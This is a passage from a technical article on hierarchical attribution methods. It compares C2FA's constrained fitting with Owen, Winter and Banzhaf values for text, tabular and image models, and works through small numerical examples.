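Each diagonal entry is the number of masks, out of twelve, that keep a given word, and each other entry is the number that keep both words of a pair. Each entry on the right-hand side is 2 because both masks with an output of 1 keep every word. By symmetry, words 1 and 2 have the same score $a$. If word 3 scores $c$, then $10a + 3c = 2$ and $6a + 6c = 2$, so $a = 1/7$ and $c = 4/21$. The sentence scores are $2/7$ for A and $4/21$ for B.

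Sentence B and its only word now have the same score, as they should. It lies between their separate scores of 1/3 and 1/8, just as the score of sentence A lies between 1/3 and 1/4. How far the compromise leans towards either level depends on the number of queries, because C2FA adds up the errors instead of averaging them at each level. The table shows what happens if we count each sentence mask several times:

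| Times each sentence mask counts | Words 1 and 2 | Sentence A | Sentence B and word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bottom-up) | 0.125 each | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.143 each | 0.286 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.162 each | 0.324 | 0.297 |
| Without limit | 0.167 each | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The model needs all three words, and every row describes it consistently. If a user runs more sentence queries, all the scores will change, even if the additional outputs contain nothing new.

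The constraint also spreads missingness bias across the two levels, which reduces it at one level and can increase it at the other. This qualifies a claim by Yoshikawa and colleagues that the constraint mitigates the bias. A regression can't identify which of two conflicting sets of outputs the masking has distorted. If hiding scattered words distorts the model's outputs but hiding whole sentences doesn't, joint estimation makes the word scores more accurate and the sentence scores less accurate. If the sentence masks cause the distortion instead, the word scores become less accurate.

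### What the sentence queries contribute

Predictions for sentence queries depend on $\beta$ only through $M\beta$. If we raise one word's score by 0.2 and lower another's in the same sentence by 0.2, the predictions for all sentence masks stay the same. These queries therefore determine the total for each sentence, but only the word queries and the penalty determine how that total is divided among the words.

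Consider a text with two sentences of two words each, and a model that outputs 1 if word 1 is present and 0 otherwise. The correct word scores are (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppose we have one word query, which keeps words 1 and 3 and returns 1, and two sentence queries, which show that the first sentence alone gives 1 and the second alone gives 0. Many sets of scores fit, so we add a very small penalty on the squared word scores, which picks the smallest set:

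| Queries | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word query only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The two sentence queries only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Singling out word 1 takes both kinds of query, because the word query cannot separate it from word 3 and the sentence queries cannot separate it from word 2. The sentence queries rule out the second sentence, so most of the credit from the word query goes to word 1, the word it kept in the first sentence. The estimated scores are still some distance from the true ones, and words 3 and 4 receive opposite scores that sum to zero.

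With plenty of word queries, the picture is quite different. Take sentences of 20 words and the same conditions as for the errors of sums in bottom-up estimation: random masks, a constant term, and surrogates that miss the outputs by about $s = 0.1$. For a sentence of $D$ words, the joint fit has a standard error of about

$$2s\Big/\sqrt{N_H + N_L/D}$$

for the sentence's score. One sentence query is thus worth $D$ word queries for estimating the total. For the difference between two words in the same sentence, the standard error is $2s\sqrt{2/N_L}$, which doesn't involve $N_H$ at all. Starting from 400 word queries, we can compare two ways of spending 50 more:

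| Queries | Error in a sentence's score | Error in a word's score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 word queries | 0.045 | 0.0100 |
| 400 word and 50 sentence queries | 0.024 | 0.0098 |
| 450 word queries | 0.042 | 0.0094 |

The sentence queries nearly halve the error in the sentence's score but hardly reduce the error in the scores of individual words, for which it is better to use more word queries. Joint estimation can therefore improve word scores substantially only when word queries are scarce and the main uncertainty is which sentence contains the decisive words. This agrees with the experiments of Yoshikawa and colleagues, where C2FA's lead in locating the right superpixels was largest with few superpixel queries.

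### A theorem that cannot hold

A 2025 revision of the preprint adds a theoretical analysis in which Yoshikawa and colleagues show that an optimal pair of scores exists and is unique. They assume that the losses and penalties are convex, the outputs are bounded, and the mask matrices have full column rank (no feature's column is a linear combination of the others).

Both results are correct under these assumptions, although the proof of existence needs a small repair. In the version published at IJCAI, an AI conference, Yoshikawa and colleagues sketch a proof that assumes a convex function with a lower bound must reach its minimum on a closed set. The function $e^{-x}$ is a counterexample because it approaches zero but never reaches it. Full column rank fixes the proof because the squared error then grows without limit in every direction, as does a squared penalty.

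According to Theorem 4.8, if the separate optima, $\tilde\alpha$ and $\tilde\beta$, violate the consistency property, the joint optimum has a strictly lower objective value than they do. This is impossible. $\tilde\alpha$ minimizes the sentence part of the objective and $\tilde\beta$ minimizes the word part, so no other pair can have a lower total, including the pairs that satisfy the consistency constraint.

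In the running example, we can compare the objective for four pairs of scores:

| Estimation | Sentence part | Word part | Total | Sums match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.167 | 0.313 | 23/48 = 0.479 | No |
| Joint | 0.196 | 0.328 | 11/21 = 0.524 | Yes |
| Bottom-up | 0.234 | 0.313 | 35/64 = 0.547 | Yes |
| Top-down, equal shares | 0.167 | 0.444 | 11/18 = 0.611 | Yes |

The joint optimum is worse than the separate one. The preprint's proof that it is better is invalid because it compares the constrained optimum with points that violate the constraint.

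The theorem also appears in the IJCAI version, with a different proof sketch. Yoshikawa and colleagues replace $\tilde\alpha$ with $M\tilde\beta$, which gives the bottom-up scores. They claim that this lowers the objective, but the table shows that it raises it. Their last step, which compares the joint optimum with the bottom-up scores, does lead to a true theorem. The bottom-up scores satisfy the constraint, so the joint optimum is at least as good. At $\beta = \tilde\beta$ the gradient of the word part is zero, which leaves $M^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the sentence part at $M\tilde\beta$. This is zero only if $M\tilde\beta$ minimises the sentence part. If the sentence part has a single minimum, the joint optimum is therefore strictly better than the bottom-up scores whenever the separate scores disagree.

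So joint estimation provably fits the queries better than any other method whose sums match, but worse than separate estimation. This doesn't show which scores are more faithful, because a better fit to a small sample can be a fit to its noise. Neither the algorithm nor the experiments use Theorem 4.8. The experiments compare the estimated scores with labels and with the model's behaviour.

### Few queries and the error bound

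The assumption of full column rank can fail when there are few queries. It requires at least as many word queries as words and at least as many sentence queries as sentences. Yoshikawa and colleagues use as few as five photograph queries for bags of three to five photographs. With five queries for a bag of five, the masks form a random 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and only 37% of such matrices have full rank.

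At the lower level, the assumption is often certain to fail. One of their example reviews has seven sentences and more than 120 tokens, and they explain it with 50 sentence queries and 50 word queries. The sentence queries contribute at most seven independent equations, one per sentence, and the word queries at most 50, so there are at most 57 equations for more than 120 unknown scores. The solution is still unique because the squared penalty on the word scores is strictly convex by itself. But the penalty selects that solution from many sets of scores that fit about equally well, and its uniqueness is no reason to think it is accurate.

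Yoshikawa and colleagues also bound the distance between the estimated scores and the best consistent scores, meaning those that minimise the expected objective over all possible masks. Their bound shrinks as the total number of queries $N_H + N_L$ grows, but it can't hold in general with a fixed constant. If we keep 50 word queries and add a million sentence queries, the bound shrinks, but the new queries give no information about how a sentence's score divides among its words, so the error in that division remains.

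The bound is plausible if both numbers grow in a fixed proportion, or if the constant can depend on their ratio. Otherwise the error for the word scores should depend on $N_L$. The proportion also affects the target of the bound, because the best consistent scores change with the mix of queries, as in the example with repeated sentence masks.

A corollary extends the bound to the surrogates' predictions. Here Yoshikawa and colleagues separate the error caused by too few queries from the error that even the best linear surrogate makes. More queries reduce only the first. In the running example, we queried every mask, but the joint surrogates still predict 10/21 for the full text, where the model outputs 1.

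### When the model does not fit the constraint

Forcing the sums to match may worsen the scores if the model reacts differently to the two kinds of mask. In the preprint, Yoshikawa and colleagues also warn against combining different estimators, such as MILLI for the photographs and LIME for the superpixels. Each estimator weights its masks differently, so the two would estimate different quantities even with unlimited queries. The researchers suggest using MILLI's weights at both levels, but leave this to future work because no one had yet adapted MILLI to low-level features.

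The losses $L_H$ and $L_L$, which they recommend monitoring, are ambiguous on their own because they combine the error of the separate fits with the error added by the consistency constraint. In the running example, the separate fits already have a total loss of 0.479 because no linear formula can describe a product of three words. The constraint adds only 0.045. This increase is a better measure of how much consistency worsens the fit, and computing it requires no further queries, only fitting the two surrogates separately to the outputs already collected.

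Even this comparison fails when there are fewer queries than words, because the word scores can usually fit the word queries and also match any sentence totals. With a weak penalty, both losses then stay near their values from the separate fits, however poorly the property describes the model. A more reliable check is to set aside some queries of each kind, fit the scores jointly and separately to the rest, and compare how well each fit predicts the queries set aside. If the joint scores predict them worse, the constraint is harmful. This check leaves fewer queries for fitting, which matters when there are only 50 in total.

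## Which game-theoretic values add up across levels?

C2FA makes its sentence and word scores agree by constraining a fit. Some values from cooperative game theory agree across levels by definition, but the ordinary Shapley value does not. In the three-word text with output $z_1z_2z_3$, the output rises from 0 to 1 when the last word is added. Each word comes last in a third of all orders, so each scores 1/3. If the sentences are the players instead, each comes last in half of the orders and scores 1/2. Sentence A therefore scores 1/2 although its two words sum to 2/3, and sentence B scores 1/2 although its only word scores 1/3. These values are exact, so more queries cannot close the gap.

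### Why Shapley values fail to add up

Let $v(S)$ be the model's output with only the parts in $S$ kept, minus its output with everything hidden. Any such function is a sum of interactions:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T), \qquad m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

If $T$ is a single part, $m(T)$ is the effect of that part alone. If $T$ is larger, $m(T)$ is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. In the running example, the only nonzero term is $m(\{1,2,3\}) = 1$.

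Zheng and colleagues show that the Shapley value divides each interaction $m(T)$ equally among its members, so each of $t$ parts gets $m(T)/t$. When the wholes are the players, the members are the $k$ wholes that contain those parts, and each gets $m(T)/k$ however many of the parts it contains.

Suppose an effect depends on $t$ interacting words spread over $k$ sentences, and one sentence contains $s$ of them. Its words together get $s/t$ of the effect, while the sentence as a player gets $1/k$. These shares are equal only if $s = t/k$, so they agree for every sentence involved only when the words are spread evenly. If nine of ten interacting words are in one sentence and the tenth is in another, the words of the first sentence get 0.9 of the effect and the sentence itself gets 0.5.

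### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen proposed a value for players in groups in 1977. It averages what each player adds, as the Shapley value does, but only over orders in which the members of a group arrive one directly after another. The running example has four such orders:

| Order of arrival | Word 1 adds | Word 2 adds | Word 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
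| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 do not count, because word 3 would interrupt sentence A. The scores of A's words now sum to 1/2 and B's one word scores 1/2, which match the Shapley values of the two sentences.

For the general formula, let $G_j$ be the set of parts in whole $j$, and let $Q_H$ contain all the parts of the wholes in a set $H$. The Owen value of part $d$ in whole $j$ is

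$$\omega_{jd} = \sum_{H \subseteq \{1,\dots,J\} \setminus \{j\}}\; \sum_{C \subseteq G_j \setminus \{d\}} \frac{|H|!\,(J-|H|-1)!}{J!}\; \frac{|C|!\,(D_j-|C|-1)!}{D_j!}\, \bigl[v(Q_H \cup C \cup \{d\}) - v(Q_H \cup C)\bigr].$$

The first fraction is the probability that exactly the wholes in $H$ arrive before whole $j$. The second is the probability that exactly the parts in $C$ arrive before part $d$ within whole $j$. For word 1, the bracket is 1 only if sentence B and word 2 have already arrived, so word 1's value is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. As Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) point out in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, every other whole is either entirely present or entirely absent, while the other parts of $d$'s own whole can appear in any combination.

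This restriction greatly reduces the number of queries. For a text of five sentences with ten words each, exact Shapley values for the words require $2^{50}$ masks, or about $10^{15}$. The Owen values require about 82,000, since each mask can keep some words and remove others in at most one sentence. This is still far too many for most uses, so for long texts one would average over a random sample of the permitted orders.

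According to Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013), the formula can also be read as applying the Shapley value in two stages. The first stage divides the total among the groups in a "quotient game", and the second divides each group's payoff among its members in an internal game. In the internal game, a subset of A is worth what it would receive in the quotient game if it replaced A. If A were instead evaluated without sentence B, every subset would be worth 0. Word 1 or word 2 alone in place of A would receive 0, and both together would receive 1/2, so the Shapley value of the internal game is 1/4 for each word.

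*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists five properties that together single out the Owen value: efficiency, additivity, the null-player property and two kinds of symmetry. One symmetry requires that members of the same group who play the same role receive the same amount. The other, given in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), requires that two groups with the same role in the quotient game receive the same total. These properties are enough to solve the running example. The two sentences are equally necessary, so each receives half of the output, and words 1 and 2 split A's share equally for the same reason.

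### The quotient game property

The sums match for every model and every grouping. Take any permitted order and let $H$ be the set of wholes that arrive before whole $j$. The parts of $j$ then arrive one after another, and each adds the difference between two successive outputs. When these differences are summed, the intermediate outputs cancel and leave

$$v(Q_H \cup G_j) - v(Q_H).$$

This is exactly what whole $j$ adds when it arrives as a single player. The average over all orders of the wholes is its Shapley value in the quotient game, so

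$$\sum_{d \in G_j} \omega_{jd} = \text{the Shapley value of whole } j.$$

Game theorists call this the quotient game property. It is the same as the consistency property of Yoshikawa and colleagues when the HiFAs are the Shapley values of the wholes and the LoFAs are the Owen values of the parts.

The Owen value divides each interaction $m(T)$ equally among the $k$ wholes that contain members of $T$, then divides each whole's share equally among its members of $T$. A part in $T$ gets $m(T)/(k s)$ if its whole contains $s$ members of $T$. When every interaction stays inside one whole, the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

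Matching sums do not remove the other weakness of Shapley scores, which is that opposite rules can get the same explanation. If an output of 1 required any one of the three words rather than all of them, the first word to arrive would add 1 instead of the last, but the Owen values would still be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

### Winter's extension to several levels

In 1989, Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to groups that contain smaller groups. For a document, this means drawing a random order of the paragraphs, then of the sentences within each paragraph, then of the words within each sentence. Intermediate outputs cancel in the same way at every level, so the values of the words add up to the value of their sentence, and the values of the sentences add up to the value of their paragraph.

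For example, a model's output may depend on four words all being present. The first paragraph has one sentence with words 1 and 2 and another with word 3. The second paragraph consists of word 4.

| Value | Words 1 and 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Sum for the first paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/4 each | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Owen, grouped by sentence | 1/6 each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owen, grouped by paragraph | 1/6 each | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
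| Winter | 1/8 each | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the paragraphs are the players, each scores 1/2, so grouping by sentence alone gives the wrong paragraph totals. Grouping by paragraph alone corrects the totals but gives the first sentence twice the score of the second, although the two are equally necessary. Winter's value treats both levels correctly, but it gives the three sentences 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, whereas they would score 1/3 each if they were players without paragraphs.

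If every group splits into exactly two, the calculation becomes a short recursion, which Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, derive for images. At each level, the other half of the group has either arrived already or not, with probability 1/2 each. If group $T$ splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$ and part $i$ is in $T_1$, then

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1),$$

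where $Q$ is everything that has arrived so far. At the bottom, $\Omega_i$ is what the part adds to $Q$. In the four-word example, word 1 has to follow word 4, word 3 and word 2, which gives $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/8$. A balanced tree of depth $d$ takes on the order of $4^d$ queries. Since such a tree has $n = 2^d$ parts, the number of queries grows with $n^2$ instead of $2^n$.

Nested groups occur in tabular data as well as in texts and images. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) defines recursive values on a tree of tabular variables, where the level in the tree can represent how strongly the variables depend on each other.

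### Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value gives every subset of the other players the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Banzhaf value equals the coefficient of a least-squares surrogate with a constant term, fitted to every mask with equal weights. The contradictory scores found earlier, 1/2 for sentence B and 1/4 for its word, came from such surrogates, so they are Banzhaf values.

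Several values apply Banzhaf weights to groups. The Banzhaf–Owen value applies them both between and within groups. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) uses it alongside the Owen value to explain models. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value applies Banzhaf weights between groups and Shapley weights within each group. The running example cannot show the difference because the two kinds of weight are the same for two players. The next table therefore uses a model that needs five words, three in the first sentence and one in each of two others. In the column that treats the first sentence as a player, the three Banzhaf rows use the Banzhaf value and the other rows use the Shapley value.

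| Value | Each word in the first sentence | Their sum | First sentence as a player | Each of the other two words | Total of all word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Owen | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| Banzhaf–Owen | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 11/16 |
| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

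The symmetric version keeps the quotient game property, but the Banzhaf–Owen value loses it because it uses Banzhaf rather than Shapley weights within groups. Shapley weights within a group distribute exactly what the group adds, whatever the weights between groups, while Banzhaf weights generally distribute too little or too much. The symmetric version still doesn't distribute the whole output, because its weights between groups are Banzhaf weights. The Owen value is therefore the better choice for a user who needs the parts' scores to sum to their group's score and all the scores together to account for the full prediction.

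Miroshnikov and colleagues also mention the two-step Shapley value, which gives each member its Shapley value from the game restricted to its group, then divides the rest of the group's payoff equally among the members. The members' scores add up to their group's score, and the groups' scores add up to the total, but irrelevant parts can receive credit. If the model outputs 1 only when words 1 and 3 of the three-word text are both present, and 0 otherwise, sentence A gets 1/2 and each of its words gets 1/4, although word 2 has no effect. The Owen value gives word 1 the full 1/2 and word 2 nothing.

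### The scores depend on the grouping

Words 1 and 3 have identical roles in $z_1z_2z_3$, but their Owen values are 1/4 and 1/2 because word 1 shares its sentence's half with word 2, while word 3 is alone in its sentence. If the sentence break came after word 1 instead, word 1 would score 1/2 and word 3 would score 1/4. Each word's score returns to 1/3 if every word has its own group or all the words form one group. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such values for explaining models, therefore lists the Owen value as violating ordinary symmetry, which requires equal scores for interchangeable players whatever their groups.

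Larger differences are possible. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, uses apex games, in which one strong player wins together with any other player, and the weak players win only if they all combine. As a text model, this could be a rule that outputs 1 if a key word appears with at least one of four ordinary words, or if all four ordinary words appear. The key word's score depends heavily on the grouping:

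| Groups | Key word | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 0.60 | 0.10 each |
| Key word; two ordinary words; the other two | 0.33 | 0.17 each |
| Key word with one ordinary word; the other three | 0.50 | 0.50 for its partner, 0 for the rest |
| Key word; all four ordinary words | 0 | 0.25 each |

The model is the same in every row, but in the last row the ordinary words always arrive together and are enough by themselves, so the key word never adds anything.

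If the grouping is drawn at random, with probabilities that do not depend on which player is which, a player's expected Owen value equals its Shapley value. *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) proves this and reports that similar extensions of the Banzhaf value lack this property. In the running example, three groupings put two words in one sentence and one in the other. Word 1 scores 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 under them, which averages to its Shapley value of 1/3. The Owen value can therefore be seen as the Shapley value adjusted for information about the groups.

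This adjustment suits readers who first find the decisive sentence and then look at the words inside it. It is misleading for comparing words from different sentences, because a word can score low only because other words in its sentence share the credit. Text comes with sentence boundaries, but the regions of a photograph depend on a segmentation algorithm, and a different segmentation can change the pixel scores even if the model and the photograph stay the same.

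### Several columns for one category

Many tables contain categorical variables, such as type of car, which most models cannot use directly. One-hot encoding replaces such a variable with one column per category, putting a 1 in the column of the category that applies and a 0 in the others. Dummy encoding does the same but leaves out one category. The original variable is the whole, and its columns are the parts. Users usually want only the score of the whole, and often compute it by adding the Shapley values of its columns.

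Adding up the scores of a feature's columns can give different totals for two models that agree on every possible input. Suppose a model predicts an insurance claim for sports cars driven in a city, and we explain that prediction by comparison with a minivan in the countryside. One version of the model checks the city column and the sports-car column. Another also checks that the minivan column is 0. The two versions agree on every row that can occur, since no car is both a sports car and a minivan. In the first version, the city and sports-car columns score 1/2 each, so the type of car scores 1/2. In the second, all three columns are necessary and score 1/3 each, so the type of car scores 2/3. The difference comes from masks that change only one of the two car columns, which describe a car of both types or of neither. If the two car columns form a single player, the type of car scores 1/2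 in either version.

Averaging over hidden columns given the visible ones avoids such impossible rows, but the sums can still be wrong. Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1, a category is $a$ or $b$, and all four combinations are equally likely. The model outputs 1 when $X = 1$ and the category is $a$, and 0 otherwise. For an input with an output of 1, $X$ and the category each have a Shapley value of 3/8. If two columns encode the category, the second one added contributes nothing because the first already reveals the category. The value of $X$ rises to 5/12, because a category column is now more likely to be added before it, and the values of the two category columns sum to 1/3 instead of 3/8. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe a similar problem in models with many highly dependent variables, where a meaningful contribution is spread so thinly that those variables fall to the bottom of the ranking.

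Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, study this second way of averaging. They call the usual practice of adding up the columns' Shapley values "generally not justified and false", and prove that treating all the columns of a categorical variable as one player gives exactly the Shapley value of the original variable. The other variables also keep their original values. In a simulation with one categorical and three numerical variables, the summed score for the categorical variable changed sign between one-hot and dummy encoding, and its sign was often wrong. The errors were large in almost all of 1,000 simulated cases, and much worse with dummy encoding than with one-hot.

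They also trained a random forest on census data, using only marital status, type of employer, race and education. For 10% of 5,000 people, summed scores ranked the variables differently from scores calculated for whole variables. Over the whole sample, education looked important when scores were summed and unimportant when whole variables were scored. Amoukou and colleagues note that the share of changed rankings depends on the data. Even so, a mistake in one case out of ten matters when someone must give an applicant the main reason for a decision, especially as the correct calculation has fewer players and so takes less computation.

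Jullum and colleagues propose the same treatment of encoded categories as one use of groupShapley, which treats groups of features as the players. They also use it to make long explanations readable, as in their example of a random forest that predicts car insurance claims from 23 features. They sort the features into personal information, track record and information about the car. For a driver with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, the track record raised the predicted probability of a claim considerably. For a 60-year-old doctor with three recent claims and a red sports car, the track record also raised the probability, but his personal information lowered it.

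Three group scores cannot show whether the penalty points or the revoked licence mattered more. Owen values would divide the group's score among its features without changing it. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer sums of ordinary Shapley values to the group scores, which are faster to compute.

They suggest trying several groupings of the same features, by subject or by statistical dependence. But Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings come from different games and are not directly comparable. A higher score for income in one grouping than in another does not necessarily mean that the model relied on it more. They add that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. The group score does not show which is the case.

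### Searching for the groups

The methods so far take the groups as given. *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) instead looks for groups that do not interact with each other, so that the output is a sum with one term per group. Each group gets a single score, which is the change in output when only its features are revealed.

For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley value gives each feature 1. Sivill and Flach object that changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ would alter the output twice as much as changing $x_1$. Their method gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$. They prove that these are the Shapley values of a game with the groups as players. When groups don't interact, each group adds the same amount regardless of which groups were added before it, so any average of its contributions equals that amount.

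To find the groups, the algorithm tests a feature against all the remaining ones at once. It treats two sets $X$ and $Y$ as interacting if

$$|v(X \cup Y) - v(X) - v(Y)| > \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. If the test is positive, the algorithm splits the remaining features into halves and tests each half, until it has found the individual features that interact. The number of steps grows as $n \log n$ for $n$ features. Sivill and Flach compute the test on randomly drawn data points, which matters because opposite interactions can cancel at a particular one. In $x_1(x_2 - x_3)$ with all inputs equal to 1 and a zero baseline, testing $x_1$ against the other two gives exactly 0, although $x_1$ interacts with both.

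The method also works with averages over hidden features given the visible ones. It can then group features because they are related in the data, even if the model never combines them. It would usually group the columns of one category without anyone specifying the group.

For nested inputs, the groups that Shapley Sets finds need not match the wholes. In the running example, all three words form one group, which crosses the sentence boundary and has a score of 1. If word 1 interacts with word 2, word 2 with word 3, and so on through a text, the whole text becomes one group and the explanation is a single number. This is likely with a language model, because every word can influence how the model processes the others. Shapley Sets is more promising for tables, where a model may well be a sum of a few separate terms.

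### Agreement by definition and agreement by constraint

The Owen value and C2FA both satisfy the consistency property, but they give quite different scores in the running example:

| Method | Words 1 and 2 | Sentence A | Word 3 | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, separately at each level | 1/3 each | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Owen value for words, Shapley value for sentences | 1/4 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
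| C2FA, every mask counted once | 1/7 each | 2/7 | 4/21 | 4/21 |

The Owen value gives sentences the same scores they would have if they were not split into words and adjusts only the word scores, whereas C2FA adjusts both levels. The Owen values add up to the full output of 1, while C2FA's scores add up to only 10/21.

C2FA's advantage is that it needs very few queries. Following one random order through a text of 120 words takes 121 queries, counting the empty and the full text, whereas Yoshikawa and colleagues explained a review of about that length with 100. But one order is far too few for reliable Owen values. In the order 3, 1, 2 of the running example, word 2 and sentence A both score 1 and everything else scores 0. The sums match exactly, as they do in every permitted order, but all five scores are wrong by at least 1/4.

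In a sample, the word scores in a sentence add up to the sentence's score only if both come from the same orders. Estimating the two from separate samples again produces a gap, caused by sampling error alone. With few sentences, one can compute the sentences' Shapley values exactly (seven sentences have 128 masks) and use the gap to judge how reliable the sampled word scores are. Unlike C2FA, the Owen value has no fit to check for signs of conflict between the levels, and its exact sums match even if the model reacts mainly to the mask tokens.

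## How are image regions and their parts scored together?

A photograph is not already divided into regions, so a method that scores regions and their parts must build a hierarchy, usually a tree with the whole image at the top and smaller regions at each level below. Most such methods divide each region's score among its parts using the Owen value or Winter's extension of it. When computed exactly, the parts' scores add up to the score of their whole for any tree. The choice of tree still determines how many queries are needed to reach the relevant pixels, and it can change the scores.

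### The Partition explainer

SHAP, a Python library for Shapley-based explanations, includes a Partition explainer that computes scores recursively through a hierarchy of features. Its documentation calls the results Owen values, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* notes that Owen values for nested groups are also called Winter values.

The usual hierarchy for images is a grid. The explainer cuts the image in half across its longer side, then repeats this on each half, if necessary down to single pixels. The binary recursion for Winter's value then scores each half by averaging the effect of revealing it when the other half is hidden and when the other half is visible.

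Suppose a photograph has 400 pixels, and the model's output for "cat" is 0.9 for the full image and 0 for a fully hidden one. It is 0.6 with only the left half visible and 0.1 with only the right half visible. The scores of the halves are then

$$\text{left: } \tfrac12(0.6 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.7, \qquad \text{right: } \tfrac12(0.1 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.6) = 0.2.$$

To divide the left half into a top and a bottom quarter, the explainer repeats the calculation once with the right half hidden and once with it visible. Let the output be 0.4 for the top quarter alone, 0.1 for the bottom quarter alone, 0.7 for the top quarter with the right half, and 0.2 for the bottom quarter with the right half:

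| | Right half hidden | Right half visible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | ½(0.4 − 0) + ½(0.6 − 0.1) = 0.45 | ½(0.7 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Bottom quarter | ½(0.1 − 0) + ½(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.15 | ½(0.2 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The scores of the two quarters add up to 0.7, the score of the left half. If the top quarter is indivisible, each of its 100 pixels receives 0.55/100 = 0.0055. This even spread is only a convention, since no query has hidden only part of the quarter.

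The example takes eight queries, including the full and the empty image. Each level of the tree has four times as many cases to split as the level above, and each split takes two queries. Not counting the full and the empty image, a tree of depth 1, 2 or 3 takes 2, 10 or 42 queries, and one of depth $d$ takes $\tfrac23(4^d - 1)$. Rashid and colleagues, who derive the recurrence, print $d-1$ in place of $d$, which is one level off. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 queries are enough to expand the whole tree to depth 5, which gives 32 blocks of 1,568 pixels each. Expanding it down to individual pixels would take more than a billion queries.

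The user therefore sets a budget. According to Rashid and colleagues, the explainer always splits the region with the highest total score next, and when the budget runs out, it spreads each unsplit region's score evenly over its pixels. This splitting rule can overlook a region whose halves score 0.4 and −0.4, because its total is zero. Their pseudocode instead orders regions by a weight that depends only on depth, which would expand the tree level by level.

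Stopping early does not break the sums. If $Q$ is everything outside region $T$ that is visible, splitting $T$ replaces its effect with four halved effects:

$$\begin{aligned} &\tfrac12[v(Q \cup T_1) - v(Q)] + \tfrac12[v(Q \cup T) - v(Q \cup T_2)] \\ &+ \tfrac12[v(Q \cup T_2) - v(Q)] + \tfrac12[v(Q \cup T) - v(Q \cup T_1)] = v(Q \cup T) - v(Q). \end{aligned}$$

The total is therefore the same after every split, but the scores of the parts can still be wrong. If the budget in the example had ended after six queries, with the left half split only for the case where the right half is visible, the top quarter would have scored 0.475 instead of 0.55 and the bottom quarter 0.225 instead of 0.15, though they would still add up to 0.7.

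### h-Shap

Teneggi and colleagues avoid most of the tree by making an assumption about the model. Their method, h-Shap, is for models that look for something small, such as an infected cell, and follow the standard assumption of multiple instance learning that one positive instance is enough. A region that scores zero then contains nothing relevant, so the search can ignore everything inside it:

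1. Cut the region into four quadrants.
2. Query the model on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quadrants, with everything outside the region hidden, and compute the quadrants' Shapley values.
3. Discard every quadrant whose value does not exceed a threshold $\tau$. Repeat the process on the others until they reach a minimum size $s$.
4. Give each pixel in the remaining blocks the same score, which is 1 divided by the number of such pixels. All other pixels score zero.

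The threshold can be a fixed number, such as zero, or a percentile of the scores at the same depth. An image of $n$ pixels with $k$ relevant blocks takes at most $16k\log_4 n$ queries. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the maximum is 160 queries per relevant block.

The scores h-Shap gives to the parts of a region do not necessarily add up to the region's own score. Suppose one quadrant of a blood smear contains one infected cell and another contains three, with each cell filling one block of the minimum size. Either quadrant alone is enough for a positive output, so each scores 1/2. But h-Shap then scores the parts of the second quadrant with the first one hidden, and those scores add up to 1 instead of 1/2.

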